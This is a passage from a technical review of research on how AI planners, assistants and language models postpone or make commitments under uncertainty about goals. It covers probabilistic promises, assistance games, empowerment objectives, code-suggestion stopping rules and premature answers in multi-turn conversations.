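Laidlaw and colleagues credit assistance games to the hidden-goal model that Alan Fern and colleagues published in 2014, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper, and the 2020 paper by Shah and colleagues. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) follows Shah and colleagues in setting out its version of the game with a delayed answer. Prasad Tadepalli worked on both the hidden-goal model and Turner and colleagues' paper on side effects.

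Stuart Russell, one of Hadfield-Menell's co-authors, also co-wrote a standard AI textbook that covers partial-order planning. He must have known about least commitment, but that doesn't show it influenced the new model. The available evidence suggests that the two principles are separate answers to different problems.

### Promises to other people

A planner that leaves the order of two steps open during its search affects nobody else, but a robot that leaves a choice open in the kitchen may inconvenience people who need to plan around it. For example, a housemate with guests coming may want to know whether there will be a pie by six. The robot may be able to promise a pie even if it doesn't know the filling yet.

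*Commitment Semantics for Sequential Decision Making Under Reward Uncertainty* (Durfee and Singh, 2015) works out what it should mean for a robot to promise an outcome with some probability while it is still learning its rewards. The paper calls this promise a commitment. Making a commitment rules out some later courses of action. The robot keeps its promise if it follows a policy that, when it made the promise, had at least the promised probability of bringing about the outcome.

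This definition concerns the robot's actions because the robot can't fully control their results. Suppose one pie in ten browns too slowly, so the robot promises a pie by six with probability 0.9. If the pie is still pale at ten to six, the robot can't restore that probability, but the robot hasn't broken its promise. The definition also doesn't let the robot drop the pie whenever something better turns up. Durfee and Singh note that a promise with that exception would be worthless.

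The robot can change its policy as long as the new one also meets the promise. It can therefore leave the choice of filling open, provided it can still finish in time. When only the reward is uncertain, the robot can always fall back on its original policy, because learning what she wants doesn't change what its actions do. But if it learns that the oven is slower than expected, there may be no policy that meets the promise. Zhang and colleagues (2017) handle this by requiring the robot to meet the promised probability in every environment it might be in.

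Durfee and Singh tested the idea with a robot that opens a gate for a person by flicking a switch, which works 70% of the time. A crowd may gather near the switch and make the job more costly for the robot. They compared three methods:

- The most thorough method plans in advance for everything the robot might learn about its rewards. It earned the most but needs far too much computing for larger problems.
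- The simplest method picks the best policy for the average reward and never changes it. It earned the least.
- A compromise replans after each observation, but considers only policies that begin with the actions already taken and would have kept the promise from the start. Its results fell in between.

When the deadline allowed two tries at the switch, the compromise did best with a promise of about 0.75, while the other methods did best with about 0.9. By promising less, the robot kept more policies available for later.

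A promise can also leave room for the robot to change its mind. In another version of the gate problem, the switch always works, and there is a 50% chance that the robot will find a crowd on the way. Going to the switch is worth 1.01 to the robot without a crowd and −5.01 with one, while turning away from a crowd is worth −0.81. An open gate is worth 3 to the person. If the robot promises to open the gate for certain, it gets −2 on average, and the robot and the person together get 1. (Durfee and Singh give the robot's average as −3, but their figures for the two cases average −2.) If the robot promises a 50% chance of opening the gate and goes only when there is no crowd, it gets 0.1 on average. The total is then 1.6, if half a chance of an open gate is worth half as much to the person.

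Durfee and Singh suggest that a robot could favour policies whose first steps many other policies share, which would "require less commitment in exactly how the agent will pursue its commitment". Making the crust first is one such policy. The wording is close to the old planners' least-commitment rule, though they cite no work on partial-order planning. They were still examining the idea and reported no results.

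The flexibility makes planning harder for the housemate, who has to guess when the pie will be ready if the robot promises it only "by six, with probability 0.9". Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Modeling Probabilistic Commitments for Maintenance Is Inherently Harder than for Achievement*, show that she can limit her loss by assuming the pie won't be ready before six. If it is ready earlier, her plan still works, and she may be able to improve it. Under some simplifying assumptions, her loss compared with knowing the robot's timing is at most the difference in value between having a pie available all along and never having one.

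Promises to leave something unchanged are riskier. Suppose the robot promises at four o'clock to leave the oven hot until six, with probability 0.9, so that the housemate can bake a soufflé. The matching cautious assumption is that if the robot turns the oven off early, it will do so immediately. At five past four the oven is still hot, so under this assumption it is safe until six, and she puts the soufflé in. The robot turns the oven off twenty minutes later, and the soufflé collapses. Zhang and colleagues prove that no comparable cautious assumption limits her loss in this case. Earlier researchers thought such promises were difficult mainly for the agent that has to keep them.

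Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2023), in *Risk-aware analysis for interpretations of probabilistic achievement and maintenance commitments*, suggest adding selected details to this kind of promise, though this leaves the promiser less freedom. For instance, the robot could guarantee that the oven will stay on for the first hour. The housemate could then bake her soufflé safely, but the robot would have to keep the oven on even if the person called at ten past four to say she didn't want a pie.

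## Whether learned agents postpone commitments

A partial-order planner postpones decisions because its programmers gave it a rule for doing so, and an ideal assistant postpones them when it calculates that waiting is better. A trained neural network has no separate rule or calculation that a designer could inspect. Rohin Shah, who argued for assistance games, sees this as the main obstacle to applying them to agents built by deep learning. Training searches for a program that scores well, but constrains its behaviour only on the training inputs. Many programs behave the same way on those inputs, and only some keep track of what the person might want.

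Suppose the robot trains only on pies where the crust is decided but the filling isn't. It might learn to do whatever work every likely wish requires, or it might just learn to make the crust first and then wait. Both would lead to the same behavior in every training kitchen, but not when the person has asked for apple and may need a gluten-free crust. In a kitchen with plenty of room, a robot that considers her possible wishes would then prepare the apples and leave the flour alone, while a robot with the fixed habit would mix ordinary dough.

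Researchers have tried to get learned agents to postpone commitments by training them in assistance games, by rewarding them for keeping the person's options open, and by giving language models (networks trained to predict text) an explicit plan structure.

### Learning to help build a house

Laidlaw and colleagues framed their Minecraft assistant's task as an assistance game. Earlier experiments had used fewer than 20 possible goals, far fewer than the number of possible houses here. The building site is an 11 by 10 by 10 grid. The person and the assistant can each move, place a block or break one, which gives over 20,000 possible actions. Only the person sees the plan of the house. Both receive a reward of 1 for each block action that brings the building closer to the plan and lose 1 for each that takes it further away.

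They first tried PPO, a standard method of learning by trial and error. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong and reduced its reward, so it learned to build almost nothing. It took few premature actions, but it also left undone the work that almost any house would need.

The AssistanceZero method separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. A single network predicts which block belongs at each location, what the person will do next, how much reward is still to come, and which action to take. During training, a search uses these predictions to simulate sequences of moves, and the network learns to imitate the search's choices of action. The predicted house corresponds to the pie robot's belief about the filling.

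The next table gives the main results with simulated people. One kind of simulated person only imitates recorded players, and the other also plans ahead.

| Simulated person | Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates players | none | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Imitates players | best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Imitates players | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
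| Also plans ahead | none | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Also plans ahead | trained to copy a human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Also plans ahead | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen real players then built the same house alone and with different helpers. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the assistant trained to copy a human and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

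Laidlaw and colleagues found that turning off the search after training did not change the results, so the network itself had learned the behaviour. When they removed the part of the network that remembers earlier steps, the assistant's contribution fell from about 25% of the house to roughly nothing. The assistant therefore seems to depend on evidence about the goal that it collects as the person builds.

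None of this shows that the assistant works first on the parts that many houses share. The results are totals for whole houses, so they don't separate common blocks from unusual ones. In the illustrated cases, the assistant mostly acts after the player has given a clue, for example by continuing a roof that the player has begun. In one case it acted too early and built the walls one block too high. When the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

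The assistant also has little reason to wait in this game. Blocks are unlimited, and removing a wrong block earns back the point that placing it lost. If the assistant thinks a block is right with probability *p*, placing it earns *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average, which is positive whenever *p* is above a half. A wrong guess wastes little more than the time to place and remove the block. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an agent can learn to infer a goal while it works, but weak evidence about choices that can't be undone. Researchers could get a better measurement from the same network, which gives a probability for each type of block at each location, by recording that probability each time the assistant places a block.

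### Rewarding an agent for the person's options

An assistant can also try to help without working out what the person wants. Du and colleagues estimated a person's empowerment by simulating random actions and measuring how widely the results varied. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) replaces this with "effective empowerment", which measures how much the person's actual choices affect what happens later. At each step it is the mutual information

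$$I(a^H_t;\, s^+ \mid s_t)$$

between her action and a later state *s⁺*, given the current state. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

Suppose the robot will use whichever fruit the person names, and she is equally likely to name either. Her choice then gives one bit of information about the pie, the same as a fair coin toss. Once the crust contains apples, her choice gives no information about the pie. If she would say "apple" nine times in ten, her choice gives only 0.47 bits, so filling the crust early loses less information. Unlike a count of possible pies, this measure partly reflects what she is likely to choose.

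The assistant learns to estimate this quantity by comparing states that followed her actions with states that did not, and learns by trial and error to increase it. In a grid world where the assistant can move obstacles out of a simulated person's way, the new method did about as well as Du and colleagues' method with two obstacles. With more obstacles, the new method did much better, while the older one did worse than an assistant that acted at random. The next table gives the average scores in three kitchens from Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, again with a simulated partner.

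| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring her reward | Du and colleagues' method | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In the Coordination Ring, the assistant learned to wait until its partner put an onion in a pot and then add one to the same pot, even when another pot was nearly full. The assistant thus learned to postpone its choice of pot and let its partner decide. If the partner had no preference between the pots, however, waiting only delayed the soup.

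The paper also proves that high effective empowerment guarantees a certain average reward over a range of goals. The proof assumes that the person can eventually reach every state of the world and that her goals are spread evenly over those states, though real wishes are much more concentrated. The paper warns that the objective can conflict with what someone wants. For example, parents with a new baby have fewer choices about where to go on holiday, but an assistant shouldn't discourage people from having children for that reason.

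*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) extends the theory to several people. Its measure can include what each person knows about the assistant's actions and expects of the others. In that case, a bowl of cherries that the robot prepared without telling anyone would count for less. The paper's agent plans using a model of the world, so the paper doesn't test whether a trained language model would behave this way.

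### Stopping where text becomes unpredictable

For language models, the most direct test comes from Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. Their assistant suggests code while a programmer types. Such assistants often write a long block of code that contains one wrong assumption, which the programmer accepts and then has to fix. Ellis and colleagues trained theirs to write the obvious part and stop at the next real decision:

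1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
2. Use a language model to calculate how probable the rest of the text is, word by word, and multiply these probabilities together.
3. Keep the longest stretch whose combined probability is above a threshold, 2^(−η), where the designer chooses η.
4. Train the assistant to suggest that stretch and nothing more.

In a recipe, for example, the text "roll out the crust and fill it with" might have a combined probability of 0.9, and the next word might be equally likely to be "apples" or "cherries". Including the fruit lowers the probability to 0.45. With η = 0.32 the threshold is 0.80, so the training example ends before the fruit, but with η = 4 the threshold is 1/16, so the example includes it.

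Ellis and colleagues used η = 0.32 in their tests with simulated programmers. They used η = 4 in their study with real programmers because people in a pilot study tended to prefer that value. The assistant that real programmers used was therefore much more likely to keep writing code past an undecided choice.

In the simulated tests, a language model played the programmer and tried to solve competition problems with the assistant's help. Its success rate was on average 192% higher with the trained assistant than with one trained on ordinary continuations. A double-blind study with 18 human programmers compared the trained assistant with an untrained one limited to short suggestions.

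| | Trained to stop at decisions | Untrained, length limited |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Most participants (78%) said they would rather use the trained assistant. More of them also found its suggestions relevant (61%), but that difference could easily be due to chance. All the tasks were competition problems, which differ from everyday programming.

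Predictable text may not suit everyone. If 95% of people want apples, "apples" is predictable, so the assistant will write it even when a mistake would have serious consequences. The assistant may also stop to let the programmer decide the order of two independent steps, such as heating the oven and mixing the dough, because the order is hard to predict even though either one works. A method based on probability alone can't distinguish the arbitrary choices that a least-commitment planner leaves open from the choices that depend on what the person wants.

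### Giving a language model an explicit plan

Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, compared two ways for a language model to plan when some facts are missing:

- A conservative agent relies only on what it has been told or has observed. It plans as far as a nearby subgoal, such as entering an unexplored room, and extends the plan when it learns more.
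- An aggressive agent fills in every missing fact with a guess and plans all the way to the goal. It replans only when the world rejects one of its actions.

Each kind of agent has two forms. In one, the language model writes the list of actions. In the other, it describes the problem in PDDL, a standard formal language for planning problems, and a classical planner works out the actions. The second form gives the agent the explicit structure that older planners had, but also one of their limits, because any fact missing from the description counts as false. The agent can't record that a door probably leads west, so it has to write the fact as certain or leave it out.

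Huang and colleagues tested these agents in two text-based worlds. In each of 100 Coin Collector problems, the agent has to reach a coin in a named room, one of nine, without knowing how the rooms connect. In some runs the aggressive agents received statistics, for example that one room lies west of another 83% of the time. In a version of ALFWorld, a simulated household, the agent has to move an object between rooms, and ordinary knowledge of where things belong replaces the statistics. They used three models, Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, but left Gemini out of the main household test because of its cost.

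Conservative and aggressive agents solved similar shares of the problems. The conservative ones usually had far fewer failed attempts, meaning rounds that ended in a rejected action. In the household test, however, the aggressive agents failed less often among those that wrote formal descriptions. Without statistics, the aggressive agents needed only slightly fewer calls to the language model, because most of their guesses were wrong. With statistics, they needed about 40% fewer calls in Coin Collector.

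The conservative agents followed their instructions closely and used almost no connections they hadn't observed. So these language models can avoid guessing when a prompt and a surrounding program require it, but this doesn't show that they would do so unprompted.

The aggressive agents that wrote formal descriptions treated the statistics nearly as facts, though they used the more probable ones more often. The risk of this grows with the length of the plan. If a route depends on five independent connections, each 83% likely, the whole route exists only about 39% of the time (0.83⁵). Huang and colleagues calculated the statistics from the test problems themselves, so the experiment didn't measure what happens when the statistics are inaccurate. The conservative agents never received the statistics, so part of the 40% saving may come from having the information rather than from committing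 to it.

Huang and colleagues also tried combining planning methods. A planner that started aggressively and became conservative after a set number of failures had fewer failed attempts than the purely aggressive one, with nearly the same number of calls. But some mixtures that wrote formal descriptions failed more often than either method they combined. Huang and colleagues recommend aggressive planning where statistics are reliable and mistakes are easy to undo, and conservative planning where mistakes do more damage. FLECS, the classical planner with a switch for when to order its steps, also had no single best setting.

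In these experiments, the agent is uncertain about the world, not the reward. It always knows which coin or object the person wants, so its choice is closer to BUMP's choice between assuming a bolt's size and sensing it than to the choice of a filling. A rejected action also leaves the simulated world unchanged, so an aggressive agent that walks into a wall wastes one attempt but does nothing it can't undo, such as peeling apples.

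### Settled behaviour and premature commitment

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked inside language models for signs that an agent is keeping its options open. They had Llama-3.1-70B answer 100 questions, ten times each, by searching documents step by step. They then compared the model's hidden states, the numbers inside the network that represent what it has processed so far, at the fourth step of each run. They call similarity between these states "representational commitment".

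The more alike the hidden states were, the less the runs differed in length (a correlation of −0.35). The pattern also appeared in two other models and on a second set of questions. However, much of it arose because runs that had read similar documents had similar hidden states. Similarity between the documents predicted differences in length better (−0.63), and controlling for it removed almost all of the original relationship. The relationship was also absent on the 50 harder questions.

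The measure didn't distinguish good decisions from bad ones either. Average similarity was 0.903 on questions the model usually got right and 0.932 on questions where it kept giving the same wrong answer, a difference that chance could explain. Mehta and Datta therefore say their measure tracks how settled the runs are. They call settling "premature" only when it rules out a useful revision, which the measure can't detect. A robot that always starts with the crust and one that always starts by peeling apples would both look settled, but only the second has limited what it can make.

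At the third step, they also told the model to commit to a strategy. Its runs then varied 28% less than with irrelevant text of the same length, but not significantly less than with no added text. Accuracy was 90.8% with the instruction and 92.3% without it, so more commitment didn't produce better answers.

### Answering before the request is complete

Evidence from conversation is closer to the unknown filling, because the missing information is something a person wants or knows. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) split complete instructions into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one at a time. One puzzle asks how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. The answer is five hours, but a model that answers before the user mentions the melting will say three.

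"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" reports tests of 15 models on six tasks, including programming and database queries. The average score was about 90% when the models received everything at once and 65% when the same information came in pieces. Models often filled the gaps with assumptions, proposed complete solutions too early, and then relied too heavily on those solutions when new information arrived.

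An early wrong answer didn't count against a model by itself, since the conversation continued until the model answered correctly or the user had nothing more to reveal. Early answers did harm because the models built on them instead of starting again, even though an answer in a chat is easy to withdraw. A choice can therefore become binding in practice without any physical loss.

The models didn't know that more information was coming, so answering at once might have been reasonable, as it is for the pie robot when the person is unlikely to call back. The experiment shows that early answers do harm when the rest of the request arrives, but not how often a model should expect that.

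These results come from models available in early 2025. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) compares complete and divided instructions on a panel that includes newer models such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, using 627 instructions. *Found in Conversation* (2026) shows that training can remove much of the problem, using examples that hold back an answer until the request is complete. On divided instructions, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, rose from 44.7% to 71.7%. It reached 70.1% when the model wrote its own training examples, so the method doesn't depend on a stronger model to supply them.

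That is the clearest evidence that a language model can learn to postpone an answer, but its tests have only about 100 instructions per task, and each new piece of information adds to the request without withdrawing any of it. The model might have learned to recognize when it has enough information, or it might have learned only what an unfinished conversation in this format looks like.

As future work, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training a language model in an assistance game instead. The messages would be the actions, and another model would judge the finished conversation against a task description hidden from the assistant. The assistant would then be rewarded for a useful question through its effect on the final result.

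### A test for postponement

A direct test would count the irreversible, reward-dependent actions an agent takes before it learns what the person wants, and compare that count with the optimal policy's. AssistanceZero's tests don't measure this because the assistant can remove blocks it placed wrongly. Huang and colleagues' tests don't measure it either, because the agent already knows the goal.

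The test needs a clear record of when the agent has enough information, and *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) shows one way to make it. In each of its 423 conversations, the user reveals a task in pieces, and a fixed rule labels the request as incomplete at each turn until the user has supplied every necessary piece. In 21% of the conversations, all the necessary information comes early, so a model can't succeed just by waiting for a certain number of turns. Eight people checked the conversations and found that the lists of necessary information repeatedly included details that only confirmed what anyone would assume. In the kitchen example, this would be like marking the robot down for starting before the person had said that she wanted a clean dish.

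This kind of label shows whether the information is complete, but an agent is sometimes right to act on incomplete information. In the earlier example where the person is out and wants apple with probability 0.6, the best policy waits to hear from her before adding fruit to the crust if she returns after two steps, but makes an apple pie without waiting if she returns after eight. The next table compares three agents with the best policy.

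| Agent | Fillings chosen before it knows | Value lost if she returns after 2 steps | Value lost if she returns after 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for her, then makes everything | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Makes the crust, then waits for her | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Makes an apple pie without asking | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The count alone can't distinguish the first two agents, although one of them leaves useful work undone. It also penalizes the third agent in the one case where guessing is right. A count of zero is not always best. In the example with two bowls, the optimal policy takes two irreversible, reward-dependent actions by preparing both fruits before the person is home. The test should report the agent's count next to the optimal policy's, along with the value the agent lost.

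The test kitchens have to be small enough for researchers to compute the optimal policy. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that, in repeated assistance games, guaranteeing more than a fraction 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best pair of policies would achieve is computationally intractable. In a larger task, researchers could still count premature actions, but they would have to compare the agent with an expert human or a strong search program instead of the optimal policy.

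Some of the test kitchens should also differ from the training kitchens in which choices are settled and which are open. If an agent has learned from pies with an undecided filling, the test could set the filling to apple and leave an even chance that the person needs a gluten-free crust, with her answer due in two steps. The optimal policy prepares the apples first and waits for her answer before mixing the dough. An agent that has only learned to make the crust first would use up the flour, and its count would be one higher than the optimal policy's.
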